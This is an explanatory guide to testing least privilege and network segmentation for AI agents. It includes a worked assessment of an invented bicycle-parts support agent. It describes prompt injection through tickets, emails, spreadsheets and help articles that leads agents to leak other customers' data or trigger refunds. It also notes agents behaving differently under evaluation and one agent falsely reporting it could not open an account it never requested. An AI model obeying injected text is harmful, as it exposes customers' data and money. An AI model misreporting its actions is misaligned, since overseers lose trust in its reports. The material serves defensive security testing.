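# Testing network segmentation and least privilege for AI agents connected to company tools

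## What an assessment of an AI agent's access tests

An AI agent consists of a language model, which chooses and calls tools to carry out a task, and the software that runs the model. Companies connect agents to email, databases, code repositories and cloud accounts, and each connection gives the agent a credential and a network path that an outsider might misuse. In an access assessment, a security tester determines which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there, compares this with what its task requires, and reports the difference. The assessment does not measure how well the agent does its job.

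Long before language models, engineers restricted the accounts that programs run under and divided networks so that a break-in at one point would not give access to the rest. Agents add a complication because what they do next depends on the text they have just read, some of which strangers may have written.

### A support agent and its parts

At a company's support desk, an agent might read each customer ticket, look up the customer's account in a database and post a reply. It has a tool for each step, which is a function it can call. The agent's model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model, which produces either another call or the final reply.

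A connector is software that makes a company system, here the ticket system or the database, available to the agent as tools. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent discover tools and call them in a uniform way. MCP has no access-rights system of its own. It relies on existing identity standards, chiefly OAuth, under which a service issues tokens that grant access, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

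The runtime is the machine, container or cloud service in which the agent and its tools run. A sandbox is a runtime restricted so that code run in it cannot affect or reach other systems. To use the database, the agent also needs a credential, which is a key, password or token that proves its identity. A token may have a scope, which is a written limit on the services or actions it can be used for. Services accept many tokens from anyone who presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, says that such credentials are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find forgotten ones and use them to extend its access. A tester therefore counts any credential the agent can read as part of its access, even if nobody meant the agent to have it.

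Testers judge an agent's access against least privilege, the rule that an identity holds only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For the support agent, that might mean reading one customer's account while that customer's ticket is open. A developer in a hurry is more likely to create a database account that can read every table, so that no query ever fails. Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish it for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This is fairly easy for an agent with three tools and one kind of ticket, but not for one told to find out why a website is slow. In that case, the tester has to get the company to write down what the task includes before comparing the permissions with it.

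An assessment tests an agent's effective permissions, meaning everything its identity can do once all its roles, scopes, group memberships and inherited rights are combined. The list of roles in an administrator's console is not enough to determine this. Suppose the support agent's account has a role called "support reader" but also belongs to an old billing team group whose members may issue refunds. The agent can then issue refunds, although nobody decided that it should.

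An agent may also work with delegated permissions, which are those of the person it acts for. If a support employee starts the agent and it uses her token, it can open only what she can open. If the agent has its own account, the same permissions apply to every request, whoever made it. Neither arrangement by itself limits access to what the task requires. For example, an employee who has been at the company for ten years may have access to far more than any ticket requires.

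### Two boundaries

The support agent's weak point is the ticket, because the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's words as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in something the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no password or database flaw, because the agent is already allowed to query customer records and does so on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The blast radius is the data and actions the attacker would gain by taking over the agent.

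Two boundaries limit the blast radius. Different systems enforce them, so either can fail while the other holds. The identity boundary is the set of actions the company's systems allow with the agent's credentials. The network boundary is the set of destinations to which the runtime may send traffic. It depends on network segmentation, which divides a network into zones and sets rules for the traffic between them. It depends particularly on the rules for egress, the traffic that leaves the runtime for another zone or the internet.

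Suppose the database lets the agent read only the account of the customer whose ticket is open, but the agent can also run scripts with unrestricted internet access. A customer forwards an email to the support desk without noticing that a third party has hidden a prompt injection in it. The agent reads that customer's account, and a script sends the contents to the attacker's server. The database allows the read because it is within the agent's permissions. An egress rule that allowed traffic only to the ticket system and the database would have stopped the transfer.

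Now suppose that this egress rule is in place, but the agent's database credential can read every account. The attacker opens a ticket containing an injection that makes the agent look up another customer and put the details in its reply. The data leaves through the ticket system, which has to stay open for the agent to answer anyone. The firewall rules allow all of this traffic, so a tester who examined only the firewall would pass the agent. The fix is to restrict the credential or add a database rule that ties each query to the author of the ticket.

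The tester needs negative tests for both the network and identity boundaries. A negative test attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the boundary blocks it. Some systems have only one of the two protections. An internal service that requires no login relies entirely on the network boundary, and a public cloud service, which anyone on the internet can reach, relies largely on the identity boundary.

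### Why the tester assumes that an injection succeeds

A tester of access assumes that an attacker has already injected instructions into the agent and examines what the attacker could do next, rather than trying injections and stopping if they fail. Recent measurements support this approach, though they also show that some models have become much harder to hijack.

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models for AI developers, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of model behavior. One of its benchmarks measures how AI systems respond to malicious instructions in outside content. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic's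 models came close behind. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that a company can host itself, and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations and keeps editorial control of them. It also keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which means outsiders cannot inspect the attacks.

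A rate of 2.3% is low, but an attacker who can open tickets for free can make more than 15 attempts. If each batch of 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, 30 batches, or 450 tickets, would give the attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The chance probably rises more slowly than this, because a setting that has withstood 15 attacks is likely to be harder than average, and a watchful company might notice the tickets. The attacker could also spread the attempts over many companies that use the same model.

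Attackers also adapt. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to check whether each of an agent's actions served the user's request before the agent took it. With these checks in place, ready-made injections succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average on AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 selected tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked there on an unprotected model, so the 10% does not estimate the success rate in ordinary use.

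The same team found that testing with a large number of attacks can give false reassurance. It retrained one small model on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool and, separately, on 4,282 from another. Attacks the model had not seen still succeeded in up to 47.5% of the 40 tasks after training on the larger set, and in up to 27.5% after training on the smaller one. The researchers attributed this at least partly to repetition, because the tools had found a few tricks and reworded them thousands of times. A vendor's statement that its agent withstood thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many different techniques those attacks used.

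In January 2025, NIST reported a similar gap between known and new attacks in agent-hijacking tests, where new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. These older figures should not be taken to describe current models.

An access assessment measures how much damage a successful prompt injection could do. To decide what protection is worth paying for, a company also needs to estimate how often to expect such attacks, which still seem to be rare. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit organization that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications. Because the assessment assumes that an injection has succeeded, the tester does not have to find one that works, and the findings about permissions still apply when the vendor replaces the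 model.

### A refusal by the model and a refusal by the system

If the tester asks the support agent for another customer's account and the model refuses, no request reaches the database, so the tester still does not know whether the database would have allowed access. The agent's credential may cover every account, in which case only the model's refusal protects them.

An agent that refuses once may not refuse again. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance of 1 May 2026 that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that agents can respond to identical prompts with different actions. This happens because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context varies. The guidance also warns that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation, so an agent's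 good behavior in a test may not show how it will behave in use.

The database checks the identity behind a request against a stored rule, so the wording of the ticket doesn't affect whether the request is refused. The same request made with the same credential should be refused every time until somebody changes the rule or the agent's roles. The tester can repeat the request after each such change, without involving the model if necessary.

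A refused query shows only that one action on one set of data was blocked under one credential. A request can also fail because a token has expired or a table name is misspelled, and a tester who records that as a refusal hasn't tested the agent's permissions. Checks inside the connector are ordinary code and behave consistently, but they apply only to requests that pass through the connector. If the agent can run scripts and read the connector's credential from a file, a script can use that credential to contact the database directly.

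Requiring a person's approval gives less protection than it appears to. In its August post, NIST compares frequent approval requests to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. People who want to get on with their work learn to click "allow". An approval step may still make sense for a refund or a deletion, but the tester should not treat it as a substitute for a narrower permission.

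### What the six agencies advise

The joint guidance covers more than access testing, but it puts privileges first among its risks. In its main scenario, an agent handles procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To reduce friction, the company gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the audit logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

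The attack in this story could have happened without the injection, since the attacker came in through a tool. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to its devices. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. In both cases the agent's permissions made the damage possible, and testing them would have revealed the problem even if nobody had foreseen the route of attack.

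The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up, and storing the answer, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" that is out of date. Their example is an agent much like the one at the support desk. It sorts tickets and retrieves account information, and the company has added a third-party scheduling component with broad access from the start. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored decisions and performs account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker move to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. A tester therefore has to do more than confirm that the database refuses a forbidden request in a new session. The tester also has to withdraw a permission while the agent is running and see whether the next request fails.

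The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend segmentation to limit how far damage can spread, separate domains for high-risk agents, and enclaves from which agents cannot write to logs. They list outbound network traffic among the actions that may need human approval. They also recommend using credentials that expire when the task is done and checking identity and authorization centrally for every request.

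The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would exclude many agents that companies want. It is unclear whether the support agent would qualify, because answering a question about an invoice is routine but the customer database behind it holds personal data. One could judge risk by what the agent can reach, in which case an agent confined to one account at a time might qualify where an agent with access to the whole database would not, but this is an interpretation that the agencies do not spell out. Their scenarios are also invented, and the guidance contains no measurements of how often such failures happen or how much each control helps. The agencies acknowledge that current evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording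 and only partly capture real conditions of use.

### NIST's agent-identity project

With its concept paper of 5 February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) set out to provide a worked example, using real products, of how a company could build what this kind of guidance tells it to aim for. The NCCoE proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents inside companies, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper consisted largely of questions. Besides the one about least privilege, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and which controls can limit the harm after a prompt injection has occurred. Access testers also start by assuming that an injection has occurred.

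The comment period ended on 2 April and brought more than 600 responses. The August blog post drew on them to list familiar bad practices, including shared credentials, long-lived keys and agents that run under a user's own account. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors (2026) published ten tenets in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the tenets call for each agent to have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a separation between what an agent is permitted to do and what it decides to try. The same article quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST also concedes that today's standards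 and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet.

The demonstration has not taken place yet. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the program entry for a conference talk on 10 November, describes the project as "planned". The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The center has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and it now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to produce a practice guide with example implementations and build details from its laboratory. Until the guide appears, companies can work from NIST's principles and the underlying standards, but testers have no NIST reference design to compare an agent's access with.

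## A worked assessment of a customer-support agent

Until NIST's reference design appears, a tester has to measure an agent against the company's own description of the agent's job. This example uses Marlow Parts, an invented company that sells bicycle parts online, and its figures are also invented. Its support agent reads a ticket, looks up the customer's account and orders, searches the published help articles and posts a reply. It sends refund requests to a billing agent, which decides whether to approve them and pays the refunds. The support agent can also run short scripts, because bicycle workshops often attach spreadsheets of part numbers.

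Much of the procedure is older than language models. It follows the sequence of planning, execution and follow-up in NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008).

### Permission to test

Before testing begins, Marlow's management signs an assessment plan. Scarfone and colleagues say the plan should settle the scope, who may test, the logistics, how to handle sensitive data and how to respond to an incident. It should also list which systems the tester may test and which are off limits. Marlow allows one attempt to connect to its payroll system and no other testing of it. Outside firms host the ticket system and the model, so the tester also needs their written consent.

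The production agent acts on test input, so if a test makes it send an email, a real customer receives it. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* therefore recommends testing a copy of the agent with its own memory, tool connections and permission limits. The copy needs its own memory because test text left in the production agent's memory could influence its answers to later customers.

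Results from a copy apply to production only if the two match. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards, makes the tester responsible for checking that the copy has the same application and network controls. At Marlow, every test that writes, sends or deletes something runs on the copy. In production, the tester may read the permission settings and open and close network connections, since neither changes any data.

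The tester gets a personal account, which Marlow will delete when the assessment ends. The copy of the agent gets a test identity, with credentials that Marlow keeps in a vault and will replace afterward. Marlow also creates two fictitious customers, Anna and Ben, with fictitious orders and addresses.

Marlow's administrator gave the test identity the agent's role, "support reader", but the real agent also belongs to an old billing group. The test identity therefore lacks eight of the real agent's permissions, all of them in billing. If the tester had not compared the two, the billing system would have refused every billing request, and the tester would have recorded seven false passes, one for each billing permission that the task does not require.

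Under Marlow's plan, the tester also stops if a real customer's data appears in a result, a message leaves the test environment, a test on the copy reaches a production system, or there are signs of a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testing of the affected systems resume only after the organization has dealt with the incident and approved the restart. The plan names the person who can approve the restart.

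### The inventory

The tester lists the agent's tools, identities, credentials and network paths. Developers can describe most of these from memory, but the tester also reads the connector settings, firewall rules and files in the runtime. The tester exports the permission settings on the day management signs the plan, since administrators sometimes tighten settings for a test and loosen them afterward.

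The agent has nine tools. Seven cover the work already described, one sends email and one runs scripts. The agent uses its own account in the company directory and receives a new token every hour. The runtime also contains a storage key, left over from a spring trial, that gives access to old customer exports in cloud storage. None of the developers mentioned the key. The agent's scripts can read it, so the tester counts the key's permissions among the agent's.

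A standard vulnerability scan would probably report little of this. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* warns that generic scanners miss flaws in how agents combine tools, fill in tool parameters and delegate work to one another. The problem at Marlow is that the agent has the email tool at all, alongside a tool that reads customer data. The email tool itself has no software defect.

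### What the task requires

The support manager and the owners of the connected systems now write down what the agent has to do. They do this before seeing its existing permissions, because otherwise they would be tempted to find a reason for each. The tester turns their description into permissions, counting one kind of action on one kind of record as one permission.

| System | Granted | Used in 30 days | Required | What the task requires |
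|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ticket system | 12 | 3 | 3 | Read the open ticket, reply to it, change its status |
| Customer database | 11 | 3 | 2 | Read the account and the orders of the ticket's author |
| Help articles | 4 | 1 | 1 | Search published articles |
| Billing system | 8 | 1 | 1 | File a refund request for an order of the ticket's author |
| Email | 6 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Cloud storage | 5 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
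| **Total** | **46** | **9** | **7** | |

The last column contains conditions as well as actions. "Read accounts" and "read the account of the ticket's author" each count as one permission, but the first covers every customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for agents needs a definition at several levels. For Marlow's account lookup, they are:

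- **Tools:** whether the agent has the lookup tool at all.
- **Individual calls:** whether the current step needs a lookup. A question about opening hours does not.
- **Arguments:** whose account the agent asks for.
- **Returned data:** which fields come back. The agent needs the delivery address but not the date of birth.
- **Delegation:** what the billing agent receives when the support agent passes on a request.

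### Comparing the requirement with effective permissions

The agent has 46 permissions and needs 7, so 39 (85%) are excess. Figures like this are not unusual outside AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Neither figure is directly comparable with Marlow's 85%, because the first measures permissions used rather than needed, and the second counts workflows with excess permissions, not the permissions themselves.

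The percentage also depends on how finely the tester divides permissions. If "edit an account" became separate permissions for name, address and phone number, the total would rise although the agent could do nothing new. The percentage is useful for tracking one agent over time if the counting rule stays the same. It is a poor measure of danger, since permission to issue refunds matters more than permission to change the color of a ticket label.

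Marlow could have skipped the interviews and removed whatever the agent had not used in 30 days. That would have been quick, and it would have removed 37 permissions. But it would have kept two that the task does not require:

- **Listing all customers.** A developer wrote the account lookup so that it downloads the whole customer list and then picks out the right entry. The agent uses this permission on nearly every ticket, although a request for one account would do.
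- **Sending email.** The agent emails each customer a copy of its reply, which the ticket system already does.

An attacker could use the first permission to collect everyone's data and the second to send it to any address. The usage log records what the software did, including actions that resulted from poor design. If an attacker had controlled the agent during those 30 days, the log would have recorded the attacker's actions as use too.

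Logs can also omit permissions that the agent needs. All seven required permissions happen to appear in Marlow's log, but a permission that the agent needs only during a product recall could easily go unused for a month. The tester uses the log to find questions for the support manager, who decides what the agent needs.

### Direct requests with the agent's identity

So far the tester has mostly read settings. Scarfone and colleagues call this examination, as opposed to testing, and advise combining the two. The tester now writes a small program that uses the test identity's token to send requests directly to each system on the copy, without involving the model.

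Where a web application relies on a separate programming interface, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends testing that interface independently of the application. The same approach suits agents, with the added reason that many tools for testing them examine only the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assesses PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit that automatically sends hostile prompts to models. PyRIT does not natively model authorization or the execution of tools, so any roles and permissions in its tests are simulated. It can show how Marlow's model responds to hostile prompts, but not whether the database would return a record.

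Each negative test begins with a request that should succeed. With Anna's ticket open, the program requests Anna's account and receives it. It then changes one detail and sends the request again. The successful request rules out a technical fault as the reason for a later refusal.

All 39 excess permissions work. On the copy, the program issues a refund for one of Anna's fictitious orders, deletes a dummy help article, and opens test files with a key equivalent to the forgotten one.

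#### One customer's ticket, another customer's data

With Anna's ticket still open, the program requests Ben's account, and the database returns it. The 85% figure does not reflect this problem because reading accounts is one of the seven required permissions. The agent needs to read only one customer's account at a time.

When companies share a server, the PCI Security Standards Council asks for a similar test, in which testers log in with one company's permissions and check that they can reach only that company's card data. An agent may also carry information from one customer to the next in its memory, so the tester puts a unique code in Anna's ticket, closes it, opens Ben's, and searches for the code in everything the software sends to the model. The code does not appear, so the agent passes. If employees could start the agent with their own permissions, the tester would repeat both checks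 with two employees who have different access.

#### After the token should have expired

The agent's tokens are supposed to last one hour. The tester keeps one and presents it again after 65 minutes. The ticket and billing systems refuse it. The database refuses a new login too, but it checks the token only at login, so it keeps answering requests over a connection that the connector opened before the token expired. It is still answering four hours later, when the tester ends the test.

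The tester also withdraws the agent's permission to read orders while that connection is open. The next request for an order fails because the database checks permissions for every query but checks the token only once. Marlow can therefore stop a hijacked agent by withdrawing its permissions, but not by waiting for its token to expire.

A related test covers temporary rights. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a sequence in which the tester raises an agent's role, attempts a restricted action, lowers the role and checks whether the extra access persists. The assessment runs this sequence against Marlow's real access controls on the copy, rather than simulating it in prompts, and the extra access disappears as it should.

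#### When one agent hands work to another

AWS advises testing each link between agents separately before testing the whole chain, so that faults are easier to locate. Using the support agent's identity, the tester files a refund request for Ben's order from Anna's ticket, and the billing system accepts it. The tester then successfully pays the refund using the billing agent's test identity. The billing system checks that both agents are allowed to do this kind of work, but doesn't check that the order belongs to the person who opened the ticket.

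The billing agent's model might have detected the mismatch, but no rule required it to. Next, the tester sends a correct request and a mismatched one through both agents with their models running, because testing the links separately can miss faults that build up along the chain.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of a company's different agents may combine, at the design stage. At Marlow, the support agent reads text from strangers and the billing agent can pay out money. Separate reviews might find each agent's permissions sensible, even though together they allow a stranger's ticket to trigger a payment. Removing the support agent's refund permission achieves little if the billing agent pays whatever the support agent requests.

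### Connections from the runtime

The network test closely resembles one that card-processing companies already run. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data. A company can keep other systems outside the standard's scope by isolating them. It must then test that isolation at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is a service provider, and after any change to the controls.

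In a PCI segmentation test, the tester works from a network that should be isolated and looks for machines and open ports in the card-data zone. The PCI Security Standards Council considers a system out of scope only if an attacker who had taken it over could not affect the security of the card data. The test therefore assumes a break-in from the start, as an agent assessment does. At Marlow, the tester works from the agent's runtime instead of an isolated network, and tries to reach the internet as well as internal zones.

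The tester runs a script inside the production runtime, under the account that the agent's own scripts use. Running it from a laptop in the office would test the office network instead. The script tries to connect to 12 destinations:

- **Four that should be open:** the ticket system, which also hosts the help articles, the customer database, the billing system and the model provider.
- **Eight that should be closed:** the mail server, a warehouse page, payroll, the code repository, cloud storage, the office file server, the cloud service that issues credentials to machines, and an outside server that belongs to the tester.

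The agent needs to reach four destinations, but its runtime can also reach the mail server and the warehouse page. The page lists the day's deliveries with names and addresses, and anyone who can connect can read it without logging in. It doesn't appear in the permission table because the agent needs no permission to use it, so a review of identities alone would have missed it.

For the six closed destinations, the tester connects from a permitted location to confirm that each service is running, because a connection to a server that is switched off would fail even without a firewall. Even if all six connections are blocked, data could still leave by other routes, such as name lookups, which need a separate test.

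The runtime cannot connect to cloud storage, so a hijacked script cannot use the forgotten key from inside it. But the storage service accepts the key from anywhere on the internet, so an attacker who gets the agent to put the key in a ticket reply can use it from another computer.

Marlow has only one runtime to test. The PCI Security Standards Council lets companies with many isolated networks test a representative sample, provided it covers every method of segmentation. A company that starts hundreds of agent containers from a template could reasonably do the same, as long as it tests each template it uses and checks that nobody has changed the containers afterward.

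### Harmless instructions in what the agent reads

The next test includes the model. On the copy, the tester places marked instructions in a ticket, an attached spreadsheet and a help article. If the agent follows them, it adds a meaningless code to its reply and opens a decoy account set up for the test. Either action counts as a successful attack.

This test checks which of these places can deliver outside text to the model and whether anyone at Marlow notices when the agent misbehaves. It does not decide whether the permissions are acceptable, because the assessment assumes that injections can succeed. AWS advises adding injection scenarios by hand, because automated penetration tests built around ordinary web flaws do not cover them well.

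The tester does 20 runs for each location, 60 in all. Every run starts in a new session with empty memory, so one run cannot affect the next. A run counts only if the record of the model's input contains the marked text. Sometimes the agent's search does not return the altered help article, and the tester has to repeat the run. The agent follows the instructions in none of the 60 runs.

This result is compatible with a success rate well above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 independent runs without a success is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

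(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true rate could therefore be as high as 4.9%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tickets and a 99% chance in 100. The evidence for any one location is weaker, because 0 successes in 20 runs are consistent with a rate as high as 13.9%.

More runs would lower the limit, and 299 clean runs would bring it below 1%. Even then, the limit would apply only to these instructions, in these places, with this model and configuration. A real attacker would keep changing the wording, as the University of Waterloo team's attackers did.

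A fixed access rule produces the same result for the same request, so the tester doesn't have to request Ben's account 60 times. But the tester does have to find the conditions that could change the result. For example, Marlow's database runs on two servers, so the tester checks both in case one has an older copy of the rules.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent cannot misuse a credential the company never gives it, however capable the model becomes. This holds only if the agent has no other way to obtain the credential. At Marlow, the storage key was in the agent's runtime even though nobody meant to give the agent access to it.

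### Evidence from the target systems

The agent's own report of a test is poor evidence. In one run with the marked spreadsheet, the agent replies that it "was not able to open" the decoy account, but the database log contains no request for that account, so the agent never tried to open it.

The tester numbers every request and records its time, type and source, much as Scarfone and colleagues recommend. These records also help Marlow distinguish the tester's activity from a real attack that happens at the same time. The tester then compares them with the logs of the system that received the request:

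- If the log shows a refusal for lack of permission, the negative test passes.
- If the log shows that the system carried out the request, the test fails, whatever the agent says about it.
- If the log contains no entry, the request probably never arrived. The model, the connector or the firewall may have stopped it, and the permission remains untested.

When a direct request returns data but leaves no log entry, the missing entry is a separate finding. Marlow's database logs the request for Ben's account, but only under the agent's account name and without a ticket number. After a real attack, Marlow would know that the agent had opened the record but not which ticket had caused it to.

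The tester keeps as little data as possible. Ben's fictitious record is enough evidence, and downloading the customer table would create a new risk. After the tests, the tester checks the logs again to make sure no test request went outside the agreed scope.

### A sample finding

The report to Marlow describes each problem so that someone else can repeat the test. The entry for the customer database might read as follows.

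| | |
|---|---|
| **Finding** | The support agent can read any customer's account. |
| **Severity** | High |
| **Test** | With Anna's ticket open, the tester used the agent's test identity to request Ben's account. |
| **Evidence** | The database returned Ben's name, address and order history. Its log shows the query and one returned record. |
| **Cause** | The permission to read accounts has no condition that ties it to the author of the ticket. |
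| **Repair** | Add a database rule that returns only the account of the ticket's author. Take the ticket number from the ticket system, not from the model's text. |
| **Retest** | Repeat the request for Ben's account, which must fail, and the request for Anna's, which must succeed. |

Standard scoring systems for software flaws have no ready-made score for a permission that is too broad for one company's task. In such cases the PCI Security Standards Council asks testers to give reasoning that others can follow. The tester rates this finding "high" because anyone can open a ticket and because data can leave in the reply, a channel Marlow has to keep open. The tester does not rate it "critical" because the permission lets an attacker read data but not change accounts or move money. Another tester might disagree. A full calculation of the damage would also need the number of records and their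 sensitivity.

The 60 clean runs do not lower the rating. They suggest that this particular attack rarely works, but a success rate of 4.9% would be enough for a patient attacker.

### Repair and retest

Marlow first has to change the tool that downloads the whole customer list, because removing the permission before then would break every account lookup. The new version requests only one account, and the database rule then checks that this account belongs to the person who wrote the ticket.

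Some systems derive an agent's permissions from a written description of its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the task needs. Marlow avoids this problem because its ticket system already records who opened each ticket, and the connector can pass that record to the database without the model interpreting it.

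Marlow makes several other changes:

- The agent gets a new role with only the required permissions, leaves the billing group and loses its email tool.
- Marlow cancels the storage key, because deleting the file would leave any stolen copy usable.
- The firewall blocks the mail server and the warehouse page, and the page now requires a login.
- The database closes each connection when its token expires and logs the ticket number with every query.
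- The billing system checks that the order belongs to the author of the ticket.

*Otto Support*, the security firm Bishop Fox's account of a deliberately vulnerable MCP server, recommends giving an agent tools according to its session and role, and checking the role again inside each privileged tool so that hiding a tool from the agent is not the only protection. Sensitive actions should need human confirmation outside the agent's conversation, because an agent that controls the confirmation prompt can approve its own actions. Marlow applies this to large refunds, which an employee approves on a billing screen that takes the order details directly from the database.

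Marlow tries the repairs on the copy first. Scarfone and colleagues say a retest has to be a "mirror copy" of the original test, so the tester sends the same requests from the same places. The copy now refuses all 39 excess actions and the request for Ben's account, and only four of the 12 destinations are open.

But the agent can no longer file refund requests. That permission had come from the billing group, and the administrator forgot to add it to the new role. The negative tests could not reveal this, because they check only that forbidden actions fail. The tester found it by also trying the seven required actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users along with the attacks that a control prevents. Wrongful refusals can also weaken security, because a company whose agent keeps failing may restore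 its old role.

Marlow adds the missing permission, and the next retest passes. It then makes the same repairs in production, and the tester checks them there with the two fictitious customers. Finally, Marlow deletes the test accounts, replaces the test credentials and removes the tester's script from the runtime. It also deletes the marked help article and clears the copy's memory, because an agent might later read either one and follow its instructions.

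### What to test again after a change

The results describe Marlow's configuration on the day of the test. PCI DSS requires a new segmentation test after any change to the segmentation controls, but changes elsewhere can also widen an agent's access.

| What changes | What the tester repeats |
|---|---|
| A role, group or database rule | Direct requests for forbidden and required actions |
| A tool or connector | The inventory and direct requests to the system behind it |
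| The firewall, runtime or hosting | Connections to all 12 destinations from the new runtime |
| Token lifetime or the login service | Requests after expiry and after withdrawal of a permission |
| The billing agent's permissions or tools | The handover tests |
| The model or the agent's written instructions | The marked instructions and the full chain between agents |
| The agent's task | The list of requirements, then the comparison and the direct requests |

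If only the model changes, the results of the direct requests still hold, but the results of the 60 runs do not, because the new model may respond differently to the same text.

Marlow will not always know when something has changed. The firm that hosts the ticket system could add a function to its connector, or an administrator could put the agent in another group to solve an urgent problem. The direct requests and connection tests are ordinary scripts with fixed expected answers, so Marlow can run them every night on the copy. Each time, it also compares the copy's permissions and network rules with those in production, since the two could otherwise come to differ again.

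## What NVIDIA's red team found in company agents

Marlow Parts is invented, but testers have found similar forgotten keys and unneeded network connections in real agents. The chip company NVIDIA employs a red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before outsiders do. The team describes six months of assessments in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published on 30 July 2026. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run around the clock, and people used most of them through chat.

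When the team exploited an agent, it typically found the same failures, whatever framework the developers had used. Anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, its outbound network traffic was unrestricted, and it could read credentials and other secrets in its runtime.

### Anyone on the internal network could use the agent

NVIDIA calls missing access control the most common failure. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Someone who could not open a colleague's files could therefore ask the colleague's agent to fetch them. The testers could often also collect the credentials and use them elsewhere.

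This breaks the identity boundary, and a review of the agent's permissions does not reveal it. The file server receives a valid credential from an account that may open the file, but no information about who typed the request. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the same effect in an agent that a whole company shares. A developer with no access to a code repository can ask the agent for the repository's contents, and the agent retrieves them under the company's authority.

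To uncover the problem, the tester has to sign in as an employee who should not have access to the agent and send it a harmless question, which the surrounding software should reject before it reaches the model. Sending requests with the agent's credential, as the tester did at Marlow, would not uncover it. In a second test, the tester signs in as an employee who may use the agent but has few permissions of her own, and asks for a test document that only the agent's owner may open.

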